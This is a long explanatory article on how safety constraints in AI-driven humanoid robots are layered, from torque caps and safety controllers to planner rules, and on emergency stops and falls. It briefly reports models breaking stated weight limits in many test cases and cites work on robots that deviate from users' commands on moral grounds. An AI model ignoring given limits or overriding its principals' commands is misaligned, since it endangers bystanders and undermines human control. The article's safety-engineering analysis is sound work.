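# Built-in constraints on humanoid robots: how they are designed, how they work and how they fail

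## What are built-in constraints, and where in a robot do they sit?

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs, so it can work in places designed for people. Engineers have mostly programmed robots for narrow, repetitive tasks or controlled them remotely. In the newest humanoids, AI models trained on text, images and recorded movement determine the robot's movements, so a person can ask it in ordinary words to tidy a room. Engineers don't script these movements in advance, and they can't foresee every object and person the robot will meet.

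A built-in constraint, or safeguard, is anything in the robot that limits what it can do, regardless of its task. Examples include a motor that cannot push beyond a fixed force, a separate computer that halts the arms when a scanner detects someone nearby, and a written rule against pointing a knife at a person. Research covers these measures unevenly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity, standards or social questions.

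### Three meanings of "protocol"

Writers on robot safety often call such measures "protocols", a word with several easily confused senses. Merriam-Webster lists three that appear in robotics: a code of correct conduct, a set of conventions for formatting data, and a detailed plan of a procedure.

A protocol can be a code of conduct, meaning a rule of behaviour for the robot, such as stopping when a person comes within reach. In network engineering, NIST, the US standards agency, defines a protocol as a set of rules, covering formats and procedures, for communication between systems. One example is Safety over EtherCAT, which runs on EtherCAT, an industrial network that links controllers and motors. The EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE)* describes how safety messages travel in "containers" inside the network's ordinary traffic, with extra data that protects them. A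 protocol can also be a procedure for the people who run the machine, such as the steps staff take before they restart a robot after a stop. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the fact sheet for a robot-planning model, appears to use the word this way when it warns customers against using the model in settings "where safety protocols are vital".

A single emergency stop can involve a rule that requires the robot to halt, a message format that carries the halt signal to the motors, and a procedure that staff follow to restart the robot. A badly chosen rule is still a problem even if the message format works perfectly.

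### From a spoken instruction to a movement

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, explains a design with two AI models using the example of a robot told to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. One model, the planner (the report calls it the "orchestrator"), interprets the instruction, chooses the steps and calls on other software to carry them out. With the user's permission, it looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, works out which clothes are suitable, and issues a step such as packing the rain jacket.

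The action model, technically called a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and that short instruction into movements. It splits the step into pieces that each last a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and may split those again into motions like closing the gripper. The planner checks whether the step succeeded before it issues the next. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the successor on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, which keeps the same pairing of planner and action model.

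The reason for using two models is speed. *Helix*, an announcement by the American humanoid maker Figure, describes models that interpret images and language as "general, but not fast", and the networks that drive robot movement as fast but not general. Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming* shows how slow the general model can be. Its interface accepts at most one video frame per second, and a frame alone does not prompt the model to respond. Developers therefore send a "heartbeat", a short text message every second that tells the model to inspect the scene and choose whether to continue.

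On a legged humanoid, the next stage is a whole-body controller, which coordinates the arms and legs and keeps the robot upright. *HANDOFF* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one for the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid that many laboratories use. The controller accepts a command of only ten numbers: forward, sideways and turning speed, body height, and a 3D position for each wrist. It combines these with recent readings from the robot's own body and produces targets for 29 joints.

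Motor drives, the electronics that power each joint, turn targets into electric current. In *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot, the drive divides the commanded torque (turning force) by a constant for that motor to get the current it must supply. It also multiplies the measured current by the same constant to estimate torque.

Command rates differ a good deal between systems. *OpenHLM* (2026) reports that a humanoid's action model typically sends 10 commands a second and its controller sends 50. *WB-WAM* (2026) reports similar rates on a Unitree G1. Figure's later system runs much faster at both levels, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*.

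| Level | Output | Rate in published systems (times per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Steps in words, calls to other software | 0.1 (Yang and colleagues); about 1 (Google) |
| Action model | Short stretches of movement | 10 (*OpenHLM*); 20 (*WB-WAM*); 200 (Figure) |
| Whole-body controller | Targets or commands for every joint | 50 (Yang and colleagues, *OpenHLM*, *WB-WAM*); 1,000 (Figure) |
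| Motor drives | Electric current | 500 commands received (Yang and colleagues, *WB-WAM*); 1,000 received and 16,000 current corrections (*AthenaZero*) |

These are output rates, and they can make the action model seem more responsive than it is. The *WB-WAM* robot plays back 20 movement steps at 20 per second before the model plans again from a new image, so the images it plans from are a second apart. In *CLIFT* (2026), also on a Unitree G1, the action model produces 1.6 seconds of movement and replans only when the robot has finished it. A person at ordinary walking pace covers about two metres in that time. The whole-body controller keeps running meanwhile, but one like Yang and colleagues' has no camera input. Unless another device detects the person, the robot will not react to them until the next plan.

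### Where a constraint can sit

Designers can place a constraint anywhere along this path or beside it. Its position determines what information it can use and how quickly it can act.

The lowest-level constraints are limits in the body and motors. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a trade summary of the 2025 safety standard for industrial robots, lists mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limits on motion. *Physical Twins* (2026) describes a non-humanoid test platform on which the built-in software of some of its motor drives caps torque at 0.6 newton metres to protect the mechanism from overload. A drive can respond in well under a millisecond, but it only has data on the current, speed and angle of its own joint. It has no data on what the hand is holding or who is standing in front of the robot, so a torque limit cannot take account of that person's allergy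 to the object.

A safety controller is a separate, simple computer that can stop the robot regardless of what the main software commands. It works from a few dedicated signals, such as an emergency-stop button, a scanner or a measured joint speed. It has no description of the task and cannot distinguish a person reaching out to take a cup from a person about to be struck. Stopping a humanoid is also more complicated than stopping a bolted-down arm, because most humanoids are dynamically stable, meaning they stay upright only through constant active control and fall if they lose power.

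A safety filter is software that makes the smallest possible change to a commanded movement that would otherwise lead to an unsafe state. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) placed one between two stages of a real humanoid's whole-body controller, where it enforced joint limits and kept the robot from colliding with obstacles or its own limbs. Such a filter uses the geometry of the body and of the obstacles on its map, so it doesn't respond to an obstacle missing from the map, and it treats a mug of boiling water like an empty one unless other software marks the difference.

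The guardrail sits further up, in a program outside the planner that checks each plan against rules before the robot carries it out. It can use the wording of the plan and the world model, which is the robot's stored description of the places, objects and people around it. It doesn't monitor the movement after approving a plan, so it can't detect a slipping grip or a stumble.

Developers can also constrain the planner itself, through training or instructions. The best-known example is a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives with its task. The planner has a broader range of information than any other part of the robot, including images, speech and details the user mentioned earlier, such as an allergy. But it does not receive the changing forces at each joint, and a language model that responds about once a second is too slow to catch a collision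 that develops in a few hundredths of a second.

Access rights govern who may command the robot or change its settings, and which functions the software may call. In Google's streaming interface, for instance, the planner can act on the robot only through functions the developer has declared in advance. An access check uses only the caller's identity and the function's name, so it cannot detect when an authorised person asks for something dangerous.

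*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a strict trade-off in traditional designs between understanding meaning and acting quickly, with safety filters at the fast end and guardrails such as RoboGuard at the slow end. The ten-number command that Yang and colleagues use shows why. Once "bring her the peanuts" has been converted into three speeds, a height and two wrist positions, the data no longer identify the peanuts, and no check below that point can recover that information.

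One remedy is to put a smaller, faster language model lower down. However, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that models small and fast enough to fit on a robot generally scored below larger ones on questions about physical risk. The survey also describes newer designs that add lightweight checks on meaning without retraining the model, which may narrow the gap. For now, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the fact sheet for an action model, recommends dividing the work among a reasoning model for questions of meaning, low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

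### Physical and semantic safety

Physical safety concerns forces, speeds, distances and balance, while semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things mean. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes semantic safety as common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list in full. Its examples include keeping a soft toy off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A robot could put the toy on the stove or serve the peanuts gently, at low speed and without touching anyone.

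A constraint that keeps a robot stable does not necessarily protect the people near it. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a demonstration on a Unitree G1 in which software generated whole-body motions from typed prompts and a gate screened them before they reached the controller. The gate blocked "double backflip", a prompt known to produce unstable motion, and the robot stood still until the next command. In the same sequence, the robot carried out "punch" without interruption, which was reasonable because a punch into empty air is stable. The same punch would be stable with a person standing in front of the robot, so a stability check alone would not block it.

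Other papers divide the field differently. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates action safety (roughly the physical kind) from decision safety (close to the semantic kind), and adds a third category for conformity with human intentions and norms. *From bits to atoms* (2026) divides the field historically, by the problem each type of robot raised: failing components in industrial robots, unsafe contact in collaborative robots, and unsafe decisions by AI-driven robots in places they can only partly observe. Humanoids have all three problems.

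### Enforced limits and requested limits

Some limits hold whatever the AI model produces, while others are only requests to the model. The torque cap in *Physical Twins* is enforced, because the drive will not supply more current whatever the source of the command. An instruction telling the planner not to lift more than 20 kilograms is a request, so it works only if the planner follows it.

Jindal and colleagues measured how well models follow such requests, using images and no robot. One instruction set a limit of 10 kilograms per arm, required both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms, and ruled out anything heavier. The model then had to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely handle. Across 164 pairs of constraint and image, the models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Some of those errors probably came from misjudging an object's weight rather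 than from ignoring the rule, though the risk to a bystander is the same. The models date from 2025. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that a newer model is significantly better at following safety instructions, but the limit is still a request that the model can fail to follow.

*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) presents a system in which an AI model picks a destination and a separate layer certifies every command before a legged robot executes it. The paper contrasts this with the common practice of penalising collisions in the planning calculation, where enough progress towards the goal can outweigh the penalty. The system's guarantee still depends on stated assumptions about the robot model, the map and how accurately the robot follows commands. If the map is wrong, the layer can certify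 an unsafe movement.

### Safety-rated and merely tested

A part is safety-rated when its makers have designed it, and assessors have checked it, to a functional safety standard that limits how often it may fail dangerously. For the Safety over EtherCAT protocol, for example, the developers followed the IEC 61508 standard, and the testing body TÜV Süd Rail approved the protocol. It suits applications up to safety integrity level 3, which means less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours for a function in continuous use.

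Hansen and Xu report that, in testing, Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. The result is useful, but it does not establish a limit on how often the model will miss someone. Google DeepMind does not claim one, and the ER 2 fact sheet tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the same ability in an earlier model "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

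A humanoid can contain safety-rated parts without being safety-rated as a whole. The international standards body ISO is writing a dedicated safety standard for dynamically stable (balancing) industrial robots, but in mid-2026 it was still a committee draft. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, not homes.

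## Why are Asimov's Three Laws not enough?

The best-known proposal for constraining robots comes from Isaac Asimov's short story *Runaround* (1942), which sets out Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov credited the formulation to his editor, John W. Campbell, who thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's earlier stories.

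Asimov wrote the laws to generate plots, most of which depend on the laws failing. Some of the same faults later appeared in real machines.

### The robot in "Runaround"

Two men at a mining station on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need for their life support. It doesn't return, and they find it running in circles around the selenium pool. A hazard near the pool could destroy Speedy, and the danger increases as it gets closer.

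This happens because each law in the story acts like a force whose strength can vary. Asimov ranked obedience above self-protection, so on a plain reading the robot should go to the pool whatever the risk. But the order was casual, so the pull towards the pool is weak. The robot's makers had also strengthened the Third Law because it was expensive, which increases the push away from danger.

Suppose the order pulls the robot toward the pool with a constant strength P, and the danger pushes it back with a strength D(r) that grows as its distance r from the pool shrinks. The robot advances when P is larger and retreats when D(r) is larger. The points where D(r) = P form a circle around the pool. The men try placing a destructive chemical in the robot's path, but the robot only shifts to a new route where the forces balance again. As Sermanet and colleagues recount, the loop ends when a man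 deliberately walks into the danger, because protecting him outweighs everything else.

A strict ranking would have prevented the circling, but it might also have sent the robot to its destruction and left the men without selenium. The stronger reason to fetch the selenium was that the men would die without it. A robot that had predicted this would have had a First Law duty to fetch it from the start.

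### Gaps in the laws

Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) write in *Principles of robotics* that Asimov's laws "simply don't work in practice". They ask how a robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, or obey every order when people themselves misunderstand instructions. The laws also don't define harm. A vaccination hurts, a glass of wine carries some risk, and a humanoid that lifts a patient out of bed may bruise her. A program needs a test that distinguishes these cases from an assault.

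The First Law's clause about inaction makes the law much harder to follow, because the robot must prevent any harm to people that it can, as well as not injure them. Taken literally, the clause would require a household humanoid to take away its owner's cigarettes. The owner couldn't order it to stop, because obedience ranks below preventing harm. The robot would also have to predict what people are about to do and how each of its possible actions would change the result.

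Ranking the laws doesn't settle conflicts within a single law. If two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one, the First Law applies equally to both, so it doesn't determine which one to save. The Second Law has the same problem when two people give the robot opposite orders.

Sermanet and colleagues recall that when roboticists were asked about the laws in 2009, they objected that nobody could program rules written in English. Before language models, engineers had to replace the words with conditions and numbers that a program could compute. Today's AI models can take such rules as text, but the word "harm" is still just as vague.

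### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his "ethical governor" for armed military robots. He and two colleagues described a prototype in 2009, in work funded by the US Army. The name comes from the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, which makes it an early guardrail. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a paper on the dependability of machine intelligence, describes it as a component that suppresses, restricts or transforms a system's lethal output.

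The governor first converts sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks these against prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, drawn from the rules for the particular mission. A lethal action passes this stage only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, the condition is:

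not (F₁ or F₂ or … Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … Oₙ)

If the action passes, the governor searches for the weapon and release position that would do the least damage to bystanders and buildings. It still blocks the attack if the expected damage is too high relative to the target's importance. The robot then resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule caused the block.

Arkin's team demonstrated the system on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it had permission to attack, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted the attack after finding a weapon release position that would spare both buildings, although it estimated that people in the taxi might die. The system treated an action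 as "ethical" if it stayed within limits the designers had entered, and the figures for acceptable damage were hypothetical.

The design has advantages for a humanoid because people can read its rules and each blocked action comes with a reason. But it avoids the problem of inaction by treating a decision not to fire as always acceptable. That default suits a weapon better than a household robot, because a humanoid that stops while helping someone down the stairs may cause a fall.

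The governor also depends on correct input. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this objection, noting that even people struggle to tell soldiers from civilians in wars where fighters don't wear uniforms. Arkin's team acknowledged assuming that accurate identification would become possible. Similarly, a household robot's rule against pointing a knife at a person has no effect when the vision software fails to detect the person.

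It is unclear whether the military ever used the governor. Hyman, a science writer, quotes Arkin as saying that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback". Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he believed the framework could extend to service robots and that his group had developed a version for health care.

### Winfield's consequence engine

Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, addressed the inaction clause. His "consequence engine" is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's normal controller. For each action the robot could take next, it predicts the result for the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the danger.

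*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the method with a robot and a human both heading towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
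| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If all the robot's actions are equally safe for the human, it chooses among those that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the human. When the human is approaching a hole in this example, the robot moves ahead and right and bumps into her to keep her out of it, which an ordinary collision-avoidance rule would forbid.

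Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks, one acting as the rescuer and others standing in for humans. The arena, 220 by 180 centimetres, had a hole 60 centimetres square that existed only in the data. An external tracking system gave the rescuer the hole's position and every robot's movements. The stand-ins had no data on the hole and drove straight at it, but they turned away from nearby obstacles, so the rescuer could deflect one by getting in its way.

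The simulation ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed and restarted every half-second, so each run could cover about 300 seconds of simulated time. That was enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 possible actions. The engine assumed that a stand-in would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. This was never exactly right, but the frequent restarts corrected the error as the robots approached each other.

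In every run, the robot avoided the hole when it was alone in the arena and rescued a single stand-in that was heading for the hole.

### Two people in danger

The team then added a second stand-in. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it, so that the rescuer would detect the two dangers at about the same time. The team ran this trial 33 times, and Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) gives the results.

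| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

Winfield says the robot clearly had time to rescue one of the two stand-ins in the 14 complete failures. Videos showed it starting towards one, then turning almost at once towards the other. Winfield called this dithering, and it used up the time needed for either rescue.

The robot stalled because the two rescues scored about equally and the program had no rule for choosing between them. The sensors and the simulator were working. The engine also kept no memory of its previous choice when it restarted, so a tiny change in position could reverse the decision half a second later. The successes owed a lot to chance. Small differences in starting positions and timing sometimes made one danger register earlier, which gave the robot a clear target. Unlike Speedy, which looped because two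 laws balanced each other, this robot faced a conflict within a single law, the duty to prevent harm.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is a fair position on whom to save, but a robot doesn't need an answer to that question to stop dithering, because it can pick someone at random and stick with the choice. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already thought of this, quoting a passage from his novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots settle exact ties this way.

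A later experiment added some resistance to switching. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) put a consequence engine on a NAO, a humanoid about 60 centimetres tall, and used another NAO to play the human. The software enforced its top-scoring action only if that action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which prevented needless changes of course. The tests involved only one person in danger, so they don't show whether the margin would cure the dithering. It might also cause a different failure, because if two rescues tied for the top score, the software would enforce neither.

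The NAO study tested all three laws in four set-ups, and its plots show five runs of each. The robot avoided a location marked as dangerous when it had no order and nobody was at risk, but went there when ordered. When the other NAO walked towards the danger, the robot intercepted it, even if this meant putting off an order to go elsewhere. The results match Asimov's ranking, but the conditions were easy. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, the software was given the dangerous location in advance, and the rescuer's top speed was about 8 centimetres per second.

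The study also shows how working code can define a word like "harm". The software calculated a person's safety as 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the person's predicted final distance from the dangerous spot in metres. If the result was 0.75 or less, the person's safety overrode orders and the robot's own protection. For this robot, harm therefore meant a person ending up within about 36 centimetres of a particular table. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar behaviour. Such a number would need a much better justification in a home.

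### What a proof can cover

A few dozen runs can't cover every situation, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove that a consequence engine chooses correctly. They rebuilt it in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, one robot and two humans. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine kept only the actions with the lowest total danger to humans, then chose the one least dangerous to the robot. Because this ranking is strict, human and robot safety could not balance out as the forces do in "Runaround".

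Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of events in a system. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but not that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove the narrower claim that a human did not fall in if the robot registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. The proof covers the robot's choice given its information, and a real humanoid's information can be wrong.

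One of the two humans never fell into the hole, while the other sometimes did. The robot's behavior favored the first even though nobody had programmed a rule about whom to save. Its first move always took it to the same far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its destination, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human.

Work on governors and consequence engines continues. *Mechanical Conscience* points out that both judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a machine's behaviour departs from what is acceptable. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) is about robots that deviate from a user's command on moral grounds and revise the task while carrying it out.

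### Rules for makers instead of machines

Another response is that Asimov addressed his laws to the wrong party. In 2009 the American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods argued that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to supervise it. They proposed three replacement laws:

- People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
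- A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
- A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand control smoothly to others and respects the other two laws.

Only the rule on deployment is addressed directly to people. The other two still describe how the machine should behave, and someone has to turn "suits their roles" into software. Murphy and Woods also recommended more concrete measures, such as fitting robots with recorders like an aircraft's black box.

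The Principles of Robotics go further in the same direction. A group convened by two UK research councils drafted them in 2010, and Boden and colleagues later published them in a journal. There are five:

- Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
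- Robots are products, so their designers should make them safe and secure.
- Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group suggested a register of responsible owners, like the one for cars. It also removed a phrase that would have let makers build in "self-defence" capabilities. Boden and colleagues intended the principles to inform debate, not as hard laws. A British standard on the ethical design of robots later incorporated the principles.

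This is a much better account of responsibility than Asimov's, because a robot can't pay compensation and its maker shouldn't be able to blame it. But Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, a commentary on the principles, notes that it can be hard to identify a robot's exact task within a complex system of people and machines, and that what counts as safe depends on the task.

However, the principles don't tell engineers what to program. Suppose a company builds a humanoid for care homes, registers it and accepts full liability. Two residents stumble at the same moment, and the robot can catch only one. The law may settle later who pays, but the robot must respond immediately. Its software will favour one resident, pick at random or hesitate. Boden and colleagues expect people to design robots' actions to obey human laws, so engineers still have to solve this problem. Winfield,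 who built the consequence engine, also helped draft the principles, and the two kinds of work are compatible.

Makers can still reduce the number of such choices. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, doubt that safety-critical robots should be built to make ethical decisions at all, because the same mechanism can be used to cause harm. A robot can follow a limit on force or speed without having to define harm or predict what people will do. Such limits would make the care-home robot less dangerous in a collision, though they wouldn't help it decide whom to catch.

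## How can a humanoid be stopped without falling on someone?

An emergency stop on an industrial robot arm usually cuts power to the motors. Brakes then clamp the joints, and the arm, which is bolted to the floor, stays where it is without electricity or software. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call such a machine fail-passive, meaning that its safe state is the one without power. A walking biped is not fail-passive, because it falls when its motors lose power.

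Locking the joints doesn't help either, because a humanoid's feet aren't fixed to the floor. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, the page of a German research project, explains that a humanoid with braked joints becomes a standing pendulum and topples over.

A fall releases a lot of energy. Digit 5, a new humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to the technology site techAU. If its centre of mass is about halfway up, at 0.9 metres, the energy is its mass times gravity times that height:

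E = mgh = 129 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 1,100 joules

The same robot walking at 1 metre per second has about 65 joules of kinetic energy, so falling over releases roughly 17 times as much. The actual figure would be somewhat lower, because the centre of mass doesn't drop all the way to the floor and the joints absorb some of the energy. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, about 1.8 metres from its feet. A humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

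### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. They differ in what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Bolted-down arm | Standing biped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes hold it | Falls |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Slows smoothly, then brakes hold it | Stays up during the stop, then falls unless its pose is stable without power |
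| 2 | On during and after the stop | Motors hold it still | Keeps balancing while its battery, sensors and software work |

Safe torque off is a function in the motor drive that prevents the motor from producing torque. It doesn't brake the joint, so the joint can keep swinging or sag under its own weight. Engineers use it for a category 0 stop or the last step of a category 1 stop. On a humanoid, they could apply it to the arms while the legs keep balancing, but an arm that suddenly goes limp may drop its load and disturb the robot's balance.

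None of the three categories fits a standing biped well. Category 0 causes the fall, and category 2 keeps a heavy machine upright only as long as its software keeps working. Category 1 works if the robot first moves into a pose that needs no power, such as sitting. Ding and colleagues built a stop system for a Unitree G1 that makes the robot halt and remain standing. They tentatively compare this to category 1, but note that the classification depends on whether and when the power goes off.

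### Sending the stop signal

A stop button on a fixed machine can cut the power by opening a circuit. For a walking robot, the stop signal usually has to travel by radio, as a message that can arrive late, damaged, twice or not at all.

Safety protocols deal with this by adding information to each message. In PROFIsafe, the protocol Ding and colleagues used, a sequence number reveals missing or repeated messages and a checksum reveals damaged ones. A watchdog timer detects messages that are late or stop arriving. It restarts whenever a valid message arrives, and if it runs out, the receiver stops the robot. A broken link therefore has the same effect as someone pressing the stop button. Digit uses Safety over EtherCAT, also called FailSafe over EtherCAT, which works on the same general principle.

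The timer has to be long enough that ordinary radio interference doesn't repeatedly stop the robot, but the longer it is, the longer the robot keeps moving after the link fails.

Ding and colleagues tested such a chain around a G1 that moved small cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain (a row of light beams) guarded the open side. When something broke a beam, a safety controller outside the robot sent a stop message, and software on the robot sent the walking controller a halt command. The slowest times for detection, processing and transmission added up to about 0.1 seconds. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest.

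They also broke the link on purpose in four ways, three times each, for example by switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting an antenna. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that failures are rare. At 95% confidence, the robot could still fall in as many as 22% of cases.

The weak part of the humanoid's emergency stop is its balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer and takes the place of the switches that cut the power in a conventional system. In the Siemens system that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two heavy-duty switches do this, with a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the balancing software.

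### Stopping in mid-stride

Whether a biped can stop depends on what it is doing when the signal arrives. If both feet are on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down quickly, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues point out that braking too hard can itself knock the robot over.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turn this into a measurable quantity. For a robot in state x (its pose, speed and so on), they define:

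V(x) = the probability that the stop routine brings the robot to a stable pose within a time limit, without a fall or a forbidden collision on the way

Engineers choose a threshold, and the robot counts as stoppable when V(x) is at or above it. To estimate V, the team simulated the stop routine from many moments in a task and recorded which attempts succeeded. They then trained a neural network on the results, taking extra samples from the borderline states where the network made most of its errors. The network can also trigger a stop early, while the robot can still complete one. The team ran it on a real G1, but only for a known task in a known environment.

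A system that works across tasks would be more useful, since a general-purpose humanoid may be walking, lifting or turning when someone presses the button. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stop routine that uses only the robot's own body readings and no information about the task. One network estimates the chance that the stop will succeed, and another produces a danger score learned from the robot's height, tilt and speed. If both results are favourable over several recent readings, the robot stops on its feet. Otherwise its joints switch to damping, resisting movement without holding a pose, and the robot goes down.

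In tests on a simulated G1, the stop routine succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement and failed from the other 6,391. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second. A humanoid that moves slowly near people is therefore easier to stop, as well as less dangerous if it hits someone.

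The two networks wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. But if both figures describe the same set of starts, they imply that the networks also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, so the robot would have gone to the floor unnecessarily.

In a further 590 simulated trials, Long and colleagues triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of walking, dancing, fighting and running sequences. Failures occurred in 9 of the 510 trials where the sequence's peak danger score was 0.6 or less, and in all 30 where it was above 1.0. The score could therefore serve as a warning during normal work, so that the controller slows the robot before it reaches a state from which it can't stop. But a learned estimate like this gives a level of confidence, not a guarantee that a certifier could accept, as Ding and colleagues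 say of Sun and colleagues' monitor.

### Controlled collapse

Some falls are unavoidable, for example when a leg motor fails. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged humanoid called 4NE1 that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot will try to recover its balance. If it can't, it will collapse onto itself like an imploding building.

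A vertical collapse releases about as much energy as a sideways fall from the same height, but over a much smaller area of floor, so it could miss someone standing a metre away whom a toppling humanoid would hit. A vertical collapse doesn't protect a person who is touching the robot, or a patient it is lifting. The robot also needs enough working joints to steer the collapse, and a failed knee may pull it to one side. Reger describes what the company designed but gives no test results.

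Letting the robot go limp is different from controlling its fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared ways of falling on a G1 and found that a passive collapse, with zero torque in every joint, produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. Active control softened the landing for the robot.

Most research on falling aims to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes software that stays inactive until it predicts an unavoidable fall, then takes control of the G1 to spread the impact and shield fragile parts. The software was trained to limit damage to the robot. A robot that spreads its weight over a larger area may protect its sensors but still land on someone, so a design meant to protect bystanders would also need to account for the space the robot falls into.

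Another option is to use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a California company, puts the battery and electronics in its robot's wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder said the robot "will not fall". Such a machine can use conventional stops much more easily, but it cannot handle stairs or uneven ground.

### How Digit's stop changed

According to *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' own account of its safety work, the only functional safety measure on Digit up to its third generation was a remote emergency-stop button, so someone had to notice the danger and press it.

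Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard because Digit fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. Stopping is the correct response to a lost connection for a robot arm, but Digit had no safe way to stop by itself.

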